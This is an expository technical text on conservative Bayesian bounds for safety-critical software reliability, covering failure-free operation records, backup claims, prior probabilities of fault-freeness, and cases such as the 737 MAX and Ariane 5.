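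| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

The first few failure-free demands lower the bound most. With 90% confidence in the safety claim, one success cuts the bound by almost three-quarters, because the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about half of its demands, and such a system had only about an even chance of passing the test.

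A longer failure-free record reduces the probability that the claim is wrong and limits how wrong it can be. Both effects lower the bound towards y, but, as in the previous section's running example, the bound never falls below y.

### A short formula for the bound

Finding z requires a numerical search, but a simple approximation is available when y is small and n is large. Let the bound be y + w/n and the worst point be y + u/n, so that w and u measure how far each lies above the claim. A system at the worst point is less likely to survive n demands than a system at y, by a factor of about e^(−u). Substituting this into the formula for h(z) gives

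w = u x e^(−u) / (1 − x + x e^(−u)).

The worst point is about 1/n above the bound, so u = w + 1. Putting this into the equation and multiplying out leaves w(1 − x) = x e^(−(w+1)), which rearranges to

w e^w = x / ((1 − x)e).

The Lambert function W solves equations of this form: W(a) is the number w for which w e^w equals a. The bound is therefore approximately

y + W(x/((1 − x)e)) / n.

For 90% confidence, x is 0.1, the quantity in brackets is 0.0409, and W is 0.0393. With y = 0.0005 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.000539, the same as the exact calculation. After ten demands it gives 0.00443, compared with the exact 0.00424. The error is always on the safe side, because the formula replaces ((1 − z)/(1 − y))^n with e^(−n(z−y)), which is never smaller.

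W is about 0.28 for 50% confidence, 0.085 for 80%, and 0.0037 for 99%. When the doubt is small, W is close to x/e, so the bound exceeds the claim by roughly 0.37x/n. Halving the doubt then reduces this excess about as much as doubling the length of the record. The program with a 0.1 chance of containing one fault is the special case with y = 0, which is why its worst expected failure rate was also 0.039/T.

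For a claim of 1 in a million held with 90% confidence, the bound is 0.000040 after 1,000 demands and 0.0000014 after 100,000. To find how many demands a target b requires, the formula can be rearranged as

n = W(x/((1 − x)e)) / (b − y).

The bound falls to twice the claim after about 39,300 demands and to within 10% of the claim after about 393,000. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example with 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, in which the average pfd reaches 1 in 10,000 after about 1,000 demands without an accident. The formula gives 939 demands.

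The early demands remain risky even though the bound falls quickly. Before the system starts, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in the first 1,000 demands is 0.101 for the claim of 1 in a million. The figure of 0.000040 applies only after the system has completed those demands without failure, so it does not reduce the risk of running them.

### Adding a chance that the system has no faults

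The 2011 paper removes the lower limit at y by letting the expert also state a probability P0 that the system has no relevant faults. Of the total 1 − x, P0 goes to q = 0 and the rest goes to y. Before operation, the bound becomes

x + y − xy − P0y.

Before operation, belief in fault-freeness scarcely lowers the bound, because it does not reduce x. After operation, it matters much more. For a claim of 0.0005 held with 90% confidence, the bound after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.000539 without any belief in fault-freeness, 0.000441 with P0 = 0.1, and 0.000186 with P0 = 0.5. Confidence in the claim is 90% in all three cases, and only its division between a failure probability of zero and larger values changes.

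This method needs a correction for much longer records. The paper places the probability 1 − x − P0 at a pfd of y, but once a long clean record has made that pfd implausible, placing the probability at a smaller pfd gives a higher average. With P0 = 0.5 and 10,000 clean demands, Salako and Muhammad's general rule moves this probability from y = 0.0005 to about 0.00012. The worst-case average is then 0.000024, about seven times the 0.0000033 obtained by leaving the probability at y. The corrected bound still approaches zero, but only in proportion to 1/n.

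The paper's figures for the posterior probability of fault-freeness are also too optimistic. With P0 = 0.5, the paper gives 0.667 after 1,000 demands and concludes that a long enough failure-free record can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. But the calculation uses the prior that gives the worst average pfd, and a different prior gives the worst probability of fault-freeness. A system with a pfd of 1 in a trillion also satisfies the claim, and no practical test could distinguish it from a fault-free one. The stated beliefs guarantee a probability of only 0.52 after 1,000 demands, and no failure-free record, however long, can raise that guarantee above 0.56.

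### Backup claims

A belief that the system is fault-free helps mainly after a long period of operation. To reduce the risk on the first demands, the assessor has to limit how unreliable the system could be if the main claim is wrong. A backup claim does this by setting a weaker bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), one in which the assessor has more confidence.

The simplest backup claim is an upper limit qH that the assessor considers certain. The doubt x then goes to qH instead of 1, and the bound before operation is

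(1 − x)y + x qH.

Bishop and colleagues consider a system whose probability of failure is claimed, with 99% confidence, to be at most 1 in a billion, and is known with certainty to be at most 1 in 1,000. The bound on the probability of failure is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure but 1,000 times lower than the bound of 1 in 100 that would apply without the certain limit. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of a set of new airliner models, of which 90% have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger who knows nothing more about a newly certified model accepts an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

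As failure-free operation accumulates, the worst point z moves down until it falls below qH. From then on, the operating record is a tighter constraint than the backup claim, so a backup claim held with certainty has no further effect. Since z is about 1/n above y, this happens after roughly 1/qH demands when y is much smaller than qH. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a main claim of 1 in a million held with 90% confidence, the exact calculation gives about 1,040 demands.

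The table compares such a backup with a main claim 1,000 times stronger. The assessor holds every main claim with 90% confidence. The figures are worst-case failures per million demands. In the last column, the assessor holds the backup claim with 99% confidence instead of certainty.

| Failure-free demands | Claim of 1 in a million | Claim of 1 in a billion | 1 in a million, with a certain backup of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million, with a 99% backup of 1 in 1,000 |
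|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 100 | 440 |
| 100 | 390 | 390 | 92 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The stronger main claim makes almost no difference until the system has handled thousands of demands. The certain backup reduces the initial bound by a factor of nearly 1,000, but its advantage disappears by 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues also consider using both, which gives a low initial risk and a better long-run bound. The system still needs a long time to reach the desired level, and in this example the bound is still 39 failures per million after 1,000 demands.

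Backup claims also help most when the system faces few demands at first. Before the system runs, being certain that its probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 1,000 cuts the worst-case chance of a failure in the first ten demands from 0.1 to 0.001. Over the first 1,000 demands, it cuts the chance only from 0.101 to 0.064, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands will probably fail at least once in that period.

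An assessor can state several backup claims. If the probabilities that the pfd is at most q1, q2 and q3 are p1, p2 and p3, with both the bounds and the probabilities increasing, the bound before operation is

p1q1 + (p2 − p1)q2 + (p3 − p2)q3 + (1 − p3).

For the 99% backup in the table, there are only two claims, and the initial bound is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.0101. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt that neither claim covers, so a third claim that limits this doubt would reduce the initial risk much more than any improvement to the main claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, therefore recommend seeking evidence for fall-back arguments, even if it supports only modest levels of safety.

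Strigini observes that safety analyses often already contain the evidence for such claims. If a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million were certain to be true, evidence for a backup claim of 1 in 10,000 would be unnecessary. Regulators still welcome that evidence, and he argues that they are right to do so because the main claim may be wrong.

Confidence in a backup claim has to hold when the main claim fails. With 90% confidence in the main claim, an overall confidence of 99% in the backup requires it to be true in nine out of ten of the cases where the main claim fails. If both arguments rely on the same list of hazards, one omission could invalidate both. If the backup failed in half of those cases, the overall confidence in it would be only 95%, and the initial bound would rise from 0.01 to 0.05.

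## Predicting failure-free operation from a probability of fault-freeness

The average probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures the risk of failure on the next demand, but a system's owner usually wants to know whether it will get through the next year, or its whole working life, without an accident. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore bound future reliability, the probability of no failure over the next m demands. They require only one prior belief, P0, the probability that the system has no relevant fault. Bishop and colleagues consider the pfd a mathematical detail in answering the real question of whether the system will survive.

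### A floor under long-term reliability

A fault-free system survives any number of demands, while a system with a pfd of q survives m demands with probability (1 − q)^m. Before operation, the overall chance of survival is therefore

P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^m.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) builds a theory of software certification on this formula. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so reliability never falls below P0. A failure-free record cannot reduce this lower bound, because a fault-free system is certain to produce such a record and a faulty one is not. Each success therefore raises the probability of fault-freeness or leaves it unchanged.

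Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To have a 90% chance of surviving them all, it would need a pfd of about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by classical testing takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, thirty times as many as the system will ever face. If the assessor can justify a 90% probability of fault-freeness, that supports the same prediction without any testing.

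Predicting survival from a bound on the pfd loses this advantage. Suppose that P0 is 0.9 and the system has handled 1,000 demands without failure. The previous section's formula, with a claimed pfd of zero and a doubt of 0.1, puts the worst-case average pfd at 0.0000393. Treating this average as the true pfd gives a safe prediction, but over long periods the prediction becomes very poor:

| Further demands | Survival probability from the average pfd | Worst-case survival probability calculated directly |
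|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.905 |

The middle column assumes that the system has the same small chance of failing on every demand. But the system probably has no chance of failing, and Bishop and colleagues call it needlessly pessimistic to ignore this.

Civil aviation shows why the floor matters and why it isn't enough. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the life of an aircraft type. They doubt that regulators or the public would accept this argument, because it doesn't limit how unreliable the software could be in the other 10% of cases. If a faulty version failed on 1% of flights, the risk on the first flight would be 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a failure within 100 flights would be about 6%.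 The assessor therefore also needs evidence that limits the pfd of a faulty system. Failure-free operation can provide this evidence, which can be far weaker than the evidence needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

A claim of fault-freeness is also easier to transfer from one use to another because, unlike a pfd, fault-freeness does not depend on the operational profile, as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses to them stay the same. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that such claims would suit components developed before the manufacturer knows which vehicle will use them, a practice covered by the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. In a safety assessment, a "fault" is a defect that could make the system violate a safety requirement in its intended use. A program can match its written specification exactly and still have such a fault, because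 the specification may be wrong.

The 2013 paper credits an earlier work, *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998), with formally introducing the idea. In the 1990s, Jeffrey Voas and others proposed inferring fault-freeness from tests by assuming that any fault would cause failures with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1 in 1,000 and P0 were 0.5, then 5,000 failure-free demands would raise the probability of fault-freeness to at least 0.993. But engineers can rarely establish such a minimum, because they would have to show that a very rare, unobserved event is impossible. Without a minimum, the guaranteed probability of fault-freeness stays at 0.5 however long the failure-free record, because a fault could cause failures arbitrarily rarely. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem by bounding the probability of failure-free operation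 instead, which faults that very rarely cause failures barely reduce except over very long periods.

### Finding the worst-case prior

The prior has a probability P0 at q = 0. The remaining 1 − P0 lies somewhere above zero, and the assessor says nothing about how it spreads. Let A(N) be the average of (1 − q)^N over this remaining part, which is the chance that a faulty system survives N demands. After n demands without failure, Bayes' theorem gives

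future reliability = [P0 + (1 − P0)A(n + m)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)A(n)].

The proof has to find the distribution of q above zero that makes this ratio smallest. The general argument about intervals already implies that one point is enough. Strigini and Povyakalo prove it differently, with a lemma that identifies a suitable point for any distribution. Choose q1 so that

(1 − q1)^n = A(n).

A system with a pfd of exactly q1 is as likely to pass the n tests as a faulty system drawn from the original distribution, so the replacement leaves the denominator unchanged. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers, then gives

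A(n + m) ≥ A(n)^((n+m)/n) = (1 − q1)^(n+m).

The numerator therefore stays the same or falls, and so does future reliability. The lemma also applies to part of a distribution, so an assessor can replace any component of a complicated prior with a suitable point and still get a conservative answer.

For example, suppose that P0 is 0.5 and that a faulty system is equally likely to have a pfd of 0.0001 or 0.002. A faulty system then has a 52% chance of passing 1,000 tests and a 42% chance of surviving 2,000 demands. Most of the faulty systems that pass have the lower pfd, so they are likely to go on working. If every faulty system instead had a pfd of 0.00065, each would still have a 52% chance of passing, but only a 27% chance of surviving 2,000 demands. The predicted chance of another 1,000 demands without failure would fall from 0.93 to 0.84.

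The worst-case prior therefore has P0 at zero and 1 − P0 at a single point q, and only the position of q remains to find. Let s = (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system passes the tests, and let k = m/n, the ratio of future to past operation. Future reliability becomes

R = [P0 + (1 − P0)s^(1+k)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)s].

R is 1 at both ends of the range. At s = 0, the tests would certainly have exposed a faulty system, so one that has passed them must be fault-free. At s = 1, even a faulty system never fails. The minimum lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

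(1 + k)P0 s^k + k(1 − P0)s^(1+k) = P0.

The left side increases with s, so the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. Where a ratio reaches its minimum, it equals the derivative of its numerator divided by the derivative of its denominator. Worst-case reliability is therefore

R = (1 + k)s^k.

Salako and Muhammad obtain the same condition from their general solution and prove that the 2013 result is a special case of it. The bound depends only on P0 and k. For example, if P0 = 0.5, the guaranteed chance of surviving 100 more demands after 100 without failure is the same as the guaranteed chance of surviving a million more after a million without failure.

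For k = 1, the condition is a quadratic equation, with the solution s = √P0 / (1 + √P0). The bound for a future period as long as the past one is therefore

R = 2√P0 / (1 + √P0).

Other values of k generally require a short numerical search. When the future period is much shorter than the record, the worst-case chance of a failure is close to k W((1 − P0)/(P0 e)), where W is the Lambert function from the previous section. This is m times the worst-case average pfd, so the two methods agree over short periods.

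### What the bound guarantees

The table gives worst-case reliability for three values of P0.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P0 = 0.1 | P0 = 0.5 | P0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.828 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 0.207 | 0.652 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 0.905 |

These values agree with the published ones. Strigini and Povyakalo describe a safety-critical system in a car model whose fleet has operated for a year without a failure. They read from their graph that, if the fleet stays the same size, the chance of another failure-free year is above 80% for P0 = 0.5 and above 95% for P0 = 0.9. The formula gives 82.8% and 97.4%. Bishop and colleagues report 0.94 for P0 = 0.9 and k = 5, the same value as in the table.

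The bound is most useful when a system can be tested on more demands than it will face in service. In another of Strigini and Povyakalo's examples, a protection system is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 tests, with P0 = 0.9. They put its chance of a failure-free life at "upwards of 95%", which is cautious, since the formula gives 99.6%. Even with P0 = 0.1, the formula guarantees a 90% chance. A modest belief in fault-freeness is enough here because a faulty system that could pass 1,000 tests would probably also survive 100 demands.

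The calculation also works in reverse, to find the P0 that a required reliability R demands. With s = (R/(1 + k))^(1/k),

P0 = k s^(1+k) / (1 − R + k s^(1+k)).

For k = 1, this simplifies to (R/(2 − R))^2. A 95% chance of surviving another period as long as the record requires P0 = 0.82, and a 99% chance requires 0.96. Both values match those tabulated by Bishop and colleagues. For 95% reliability, P0 needs to be only 0.50 over a period one-fifth as long as the record, but almost 0.95 over a period 100 times as long as the record.

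The bound returns to P0 as k grows because the worst-case pfd gets smaller. With P0 = 0.5 and 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case pfd is 0.00088 for the next 1,000 demands, 0.00044 for the next 5,000 and 0.00005 for the next 100,000. A system with a pfd of 0.00005 has a 95% chance of passing the 1,000 tests, so passing them is hardly any evidence against that pfd, but such a system will almost certainly fail during the next 100,000 demands.

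Aircraft software is an extreme case. Rushby and colleagues suggest that flight tests before certification might cover 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type might make between 100 million and a billion. With k above 100,000, the tests add practically nothing to P0. Rushby and colleagues propose judging the software at first only for the early months of service with a small fleet, then extending the prediction as the operating record grows. Claims about the whole life of a system depend mainly on the argument that it has no faults. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving safety cases, also recommends that the case argue that the system has no faults, that the assessor state a probability that this claim is true, and that CBI be used to turn that probability into an estimate of long-run survival.

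### Why a uniform prior gives near-certainty

An assessor who has no idea how a faulty system would behave might spread the remaining 1 − P0 uniformly over all pfds from 0 to 1. This looks cautious, since it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of its demands on average. A faulty system's chance of surviving N demands is then 1/(N + 1), and future reliability is

[P0 + (1 − P0)/(n + m + 1)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)/(n + 1)].

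With P0 = 0.5 and 1,000 failure-free demands, this formula gives a 99.95% chance of no failure in the next 1,000, compared with a worst case of 82.8%. The gap widens over longer periods. The uniform prior gives a 99.9% chance that the system will never fail, while the worst-case guarantee is 50%.

Almost all of this confidence comes from the shape of the prior. Under the uniform prior, a faulty system has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a system that passes is almost certainly fault-free. Under the worst-case prior for the next 1,000 demands, a faulty system has a 41% chance of passing the same tests. Even if P0 is only 0.01, after 1,000 failure-free demands the uniform prior gives a 91% chance that the system will never fail, although P0 alone guarantees only 1%.

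Strigini and Povyakalo advise an assessor with strong reasons for a particular prior distribution to use it, and to compare the result with the worst case to see how much the prediction depends on that choice. In this example, the uniform prior lowers the predicted chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands from 17% to 0.05%. An assessor who chose it only to represent ignorance has no evidence for that reduction.

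### One failure destroys the claim

A single relevant failure rules out fault-freeness, the only belief the assessor has stated. Guaranteed future reliability then falls to zero, however many failure-free demands came before.

Strigini and Povyakalo expect some readers to object to this "fragility", but they defend it as an accurate picture of how people gain and lose confidence in critical products. If a product with a reputation for being almost free of design faults fails, and a design fault may be the cause, its owners normally withdraw it. They might find that the cause was something else, or that the fault is real but causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. If they correct the fault, they have a new product, which needs its own prior. They do not go on relying on the old argument in any of these cases. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*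 (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) later extended the approach to systems that change.

The defence is strongest early in a system's life. Bishop and colleagues consider a vehicle that should cause less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres. If it has one in the first 100,000 kilometres, a total loss of confidence is reasonable, because a vehicle that only just met the target would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that early.

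They concede that the same reaction becomes unreasonable later. A vehicle that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. An accident at that stage could mean that an acceptable vehicle was unlucky or that an unacceptable one had been lucky until then, and P0 alone cannot help to tell which. The method therefore suits systems that should never fail, or the early operation of systems that will eventually have accidents.

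### Systems too complex to be fault-free

A substantial P0 may be plausible for a simple, thoroughly verified protection device, but Bishop and colleagues expect it to be negligible for a large control program, especially one that relies on machine learning. With a negligible P0, the bound loses its floor and guarantees almost nothing over long periods.

Strigini and Povyakalo propose a weaker belief for such cases, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". The assessor states a probability PS that the pfd is at most some very small value qS. This is also a more realistic way to use experience with earlier products, because long failure-free operation can show that a product's pfd is probably tiny but not that it is zero.

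In the worst case, the probability PS lies at qS, and the remaining 1 − PS lies at a single higher point. Compare each pfd z above qS with qS itself. On each demand, the chance of survival at z is (1 − z)/(1 − qS) times the chance at qS. This relative chance plays the part that 1 − q played in the earlier calculation, so the problem has the same form and the answer is

R = (1 − qS)^m × B(PS, k),

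where B(PS, k) is the earlier bound with PS in place of P0. A published calculation confirms this. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, work out a case with PS = 0.5, qS = 0.35, ten past demands and two future ones, and find a minimum of 0.401621. In the formula, 0.65^2 is 0.4225 and B(0.5, 0.2) is 0.95058, and their product is the same number.

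When m is much smaller than 1/qS, the first factor is close to 1 and quasi-fault-freeness is almost as good as fault-freeness. For example, if qS is 1 in 100 million, the factor is still 0.99 after a million demands. The factor matters more over longer periods because B is never more than 1, so the guaranteed reliability cannot exceed (1 − qS)^m, however long the system has run.

If qS is 0.001, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is no more than 0.37, even after a billion demands without failure. Bishop and colleagues say that such a prediction would be neither useful nor credible.

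A smaller qS removes much of the pessimism, although the benefit depends on the period of interest. With PS = 0.9, reducing qS from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million raises the guaranteed chance of surviving 10 more demands, after 10 without failure, only from 0.964 to 0.974. The same reduction raises the guaranteed chance of surviving 1,000 more demands, after 1,000 without failure, from 0.36 to 0.97.

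To address the ceiling, Bishop and colleagues propose that developers keep gathering other evidence while the system runs. Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, for example, already continue simulated driving and verification after road testing begins. The added evidence could increase PS, reduce qS, or support a more detailed prior near zero. Bishop and colleagues leave open how far it could keep pace with the growing amount of operation.

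The more detailed description may not need to contain much. Salako and Muhammad's solution for several intervals shows that any positive probability of fault-freeness makes the guaranteed reliability approach 1 as the failure-free record grows. With a 90% probability that the pfd is at most 0.001 and a record of a million failure-free demands, the guaranteed probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands is 0.37. If the assessor can also defend a 1% probability of fault-freeness, the guarantee rises to 0.997, and even a probability of one in a million raises it to 0.99.

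The extra belief can also be about a very small pfd instead of a pfd of exactly zero. In the same example, a 1% probability that the pfd is at most 1 in 10 million also gives 0.997. The low ceiling arises only when the assessor has stated no probability for values well below qS.

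## What can justify the prior confidence

Every bound so far depends on a number the assessor supplies, such as a 90% probability that a system has no dangerous fault. A given program either has such a fault or does not, so it is unclear what would make 90% right and 60% wrong. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. P0 is then the proportion of these programs that have no dangerous fault. A P0 of 0.9 means that one in ten would have such a fault, and evidence about the process can support or undermine that figure.

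### Proofs and inspections

A formal proof seems to be the most direct evidence, though it is not conclusive. The developers write a specification in mathematical language, and a program called a prover checks that the code satisfies it for every possible input. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, explains that a faulty program can still pass because the prover may have faults of its own or the specification may be wrong. Two researchers' 1982 proofs about clock synchronisation in fault-tolerant computers passed peer review, but a later check with an automated prover found errors in them. In the DARTS experiment on diverse software, a sign error in a formal specification went unnoticed through careful review and remained until testing.

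Bayes' theorem shows how much a successful proof adds. Suppose P0 is 0.9 beforehand, a fault-free program passes with probability 0.9, and a faulty one passes with probability 0.3. A pass then raises P0 to

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.964.

For the confidence to reach 0.99, a faulty program's chance of passing would have to be about 8% or less. That chance may be much higher if the same misunderstanding shaped both the code and the specification. A fault-free program can also fail, because a specification may be stricter than the problem requires.

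Zhao shows that, in general, a successful proof from a reasonably reliable prover raises P0 only if fault-free programs are more likely than faulty ones to match their formal specifications. He thinks assessors would find this very hard to justify. That seems too pessimistic about whether a proof raises P0, since many faults would stop a program from matching its specification. It is harder to justify a figure for how much the proof raises P0, which the calculation needs.

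Inspections raise a similar problem. In the earlier example, three successive checks that each caught 70% of faults left 0.27 faults per thousand lines, or an expected 0.405 faults in a program of 1,500 lines. If faults occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none remain is e^(−0.405), or 0.67. If each check caught only 30%, like the reviews in Bloomfield and Guerra's study, an expected 5.1 faults would remain, and the chance of none would be 0.006.

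The calculation also assumes that each check is equally good at catching whatever the last one missed, but a fault that escaped one inspection because it was hard to see will probably escape the next. Some of the remaining faults may be harmless, which would raise P0, but the assessor would also need evidence for the proportion that are harmless.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method for calculating the confidence that a whole safety argument provides, based on how the argument divides its main claim into smaller ones. The calculation can reveal a weak step, but its result is only as good as the probabilities that go into it.

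### The system's own record

Failure-free operation makes fault-freeness more probable. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) calculate how much of this increase is guaranteed. The assessor states P0 and a probability x that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is y or more. The remaining probability, 1 − x − P0, is for pfds somewhere between zero and y.

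The worst-case prior puts x exactly at y and the remainder just above zero, where a faulty system passes any practical number of tests. After n demands without failure, the guaranteed probability of fault-freeness is

P0 / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n].

With P0 = 0.9, y = 0.001 and x = 0.05, the probability rises to 0.929 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.947 after 10,000. It can never exceed 0.9/0.95, which is also 0.947 to three decimal places, so even an endless failure-free record removes only about half of the original 10% doubt. If x is 0.01, the limit is 0.909. Zhao and colleagues call the result disappointing.

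The limit disappears if the assessor can rule out every pfd between zero and y. Voas and others assumed such a minimum failure probability in their work on testability, an approach Bertolino and Strigini also studied. With P0 = 0.9 and a minimum of 0.001, the probability of fault-freeness rises to 0.961 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.999995 after 10,000.

These figures depend on complete certainty about the minimum. If the assessor allows even a 1% probability that the system has a fault below that minimum, the guarantee cannot exceed 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. Zhao and colleagues consider such certainty unreasonable.

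Zhao and colleagues also tried excluding priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. They argue that an assessor might well give some probability to a pfd of exactly zero, but would rarely give any to a pfd of exactly 0.1234. As an illustration, they modelled a faulty system's pfd with beta distributions and excluded those whose density grows without limit near zero or one. For the same P0, x and y, the probability that the system was fault-free reached 0.993 after 10,000 demands and 0.9992 after 100,000. Without this exclusion, the probability was only 0.948 after 100,000 demands.

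Most of this improvement comes from the restriction on shape. Under what they believe is the worst remaining prior, a faulty system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a pfd below 1 in a million. The restriction therefore reintroduces a weaker form of the testability assumption. They acknowledge that a regulator could reasonably reject the beta family as too restrictive.

### Earlier products of the same process

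Developers of critical systems often argue that their previous products have worked well. The 2018 paper models this argument at two levels. At the first level, each product has its own pfd, which determines its chance of surviving n demands without failure. At the second, the development process generates these pfds at random from an unknown distribution.

Let θ be the proportion of the process's products that are fault-free. Let L be the proportion that have a fault but would still get through n demands without failing. A randomly chosen product gets through with probability θ + L, so the probability that j products all do so is

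(θ + L)^j.

The assessor therefore does not have to describe the pfds of faulty products in any more detail than L.

If the assessor specifies too little of the prior, failure-free operation can increase the worst-case doubt. In one example, the assessor is 95% sure that θ is at least 0.9 and states one similar belief about L. After ten products with clean records, the worst-case doubt about θ rises from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the stated beliefs allow a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of products are fault-free and all the others are reliable enough to have clean records too, and the records fit that process best.

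Zhao and colleagues obtain more useful results by adding a second belief about θ and a firm upper limit on L. The table shows how much doubt remains that θ is at least 0.9 for an assessor who starts 95% sure of this and 90% sure that θ is at least 0.99. The worst-case prior gives the poor processes the highest θ and L they are allowed, so that their products pass as often as possible, and gives the better processes the lowest values they are allowed.

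| Upper limit on L | Doubt after 10 clean products | Doubt after 50 clean products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0095 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.06 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.0999 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

Whether the result is useful depends on the upper limit. If 10% of products have faults, a limit of 0.0095 means that more than nine in ten of the faulty ones would fail within n demands. This is the testability assumption applied to a whole process. A limit of 0.0999 allows almost all of the faulty products to pass, so the clean records do not help.

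The prior beliefs are also very strong. Before anyone looks at the earlier products, these beliefs imply that the next product is fault-free with probability at least 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.936. The track record can strengthen this initial confidence but does not explain its origin.

Adding products reduces the doubt much more than lengthening their records. In a simpler version of the model, with a known pfd for faulty products, ten products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduced the doubt from 5% to 2.1%. Increasing each record to a million demands made almost no difference, while increasing the number of products to 50 reduced the doubt to 0.05%, but few companies have built 50 similar safety systems. The model also assumes that all the records are equally long, so the assessor has to treat every record as if it were as long as the shortest one, or leave that product out.

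The earlier products must also be comparable with the new one. Zhao and colleagues find the comparison most convincing for a product line built by the same team with the same methods and similar budgets and deadlines. A broader group, such as all software written to a certain standard, includes more products but mixes good developers with poor ones. The assessor may also have heard only about the successful products, or some users may not have reported failures. An assessor can get a larger sample by treating one component installed in many similar plants as a set of products, since the demands on it differ from plant to plant.

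Zhao and colleagues suggest using the model in negotiations between a plant's operator and its regulator, who would argue about each number separately instead of about a bare claim that the software is probably fault-free. In one example with 50 earlier products, the two sides disagree by a factor of two about each of three initial doubts and only slightly about the limit on L. Their final doubts are 0.05% and 0.12%. If the regulator also allows L to be as high as 0.098, its final doubt is 11%, slightly more than the 10% it started with.

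### An experiment on assessors' confidence

In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed testing whether figures for P0 correspond to anything real. Their example was DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, which set 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at a much less critical level. In their theory, meeting more objectives makes a certifier more confident that the software has no relevant faults.

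The first part of the experiment would collect values of P0 in two ways. The researchers would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail from the kind of fault those objectives address. They would also count how many real systems of this kind had operated without such a failure. Comparing the estimates with the counts would show whether certifiers' confidence was realistic. In the second part, the researchers would show certifiers the whole theory, with plausible numbers, and ask whether they accepted it.

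Counting how many comparable systems have failed in use could test whether certifiers are right, whereas their acceptance would show only that the theory describes how they think. The count would need to include many systems. If 20 comparable systems had all worked without failure, classical statistics would give 95% confidence only that no more than 14% of such systems fail in that amount of use. With 100 systems, the figure would be 3%. Neither result would reveal faults that cause failures too rarely to have appeared yet.

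Nobody appears to have studied the history of safety claims to learn how much to doubt such claims for each kind of system. Bishop and colleagues still listed this as future work in talks in 2023 and 2024.

### Approved systems that turned out to be unsafe

Some approved systems have later proved dangerous, so the doubt is justified. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Bishop and colleagues cite this aircraft and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly wrong an approved safety assessment can be.

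Thorough checking has also missed faults that were not especially rare. In April 1981, NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle because the backup computer could not synchronise with the main ones. The cause was a timing fault that had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started. Such a fault has an even chance of staying hidden through 46 start-ups, and a 99% chance of exposing it requires 307 start-ups.

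The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to store. The main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software, and both shut down. Ariane 4's good record was therefore weak evidence that the software would be free of faults on Ariane 5.

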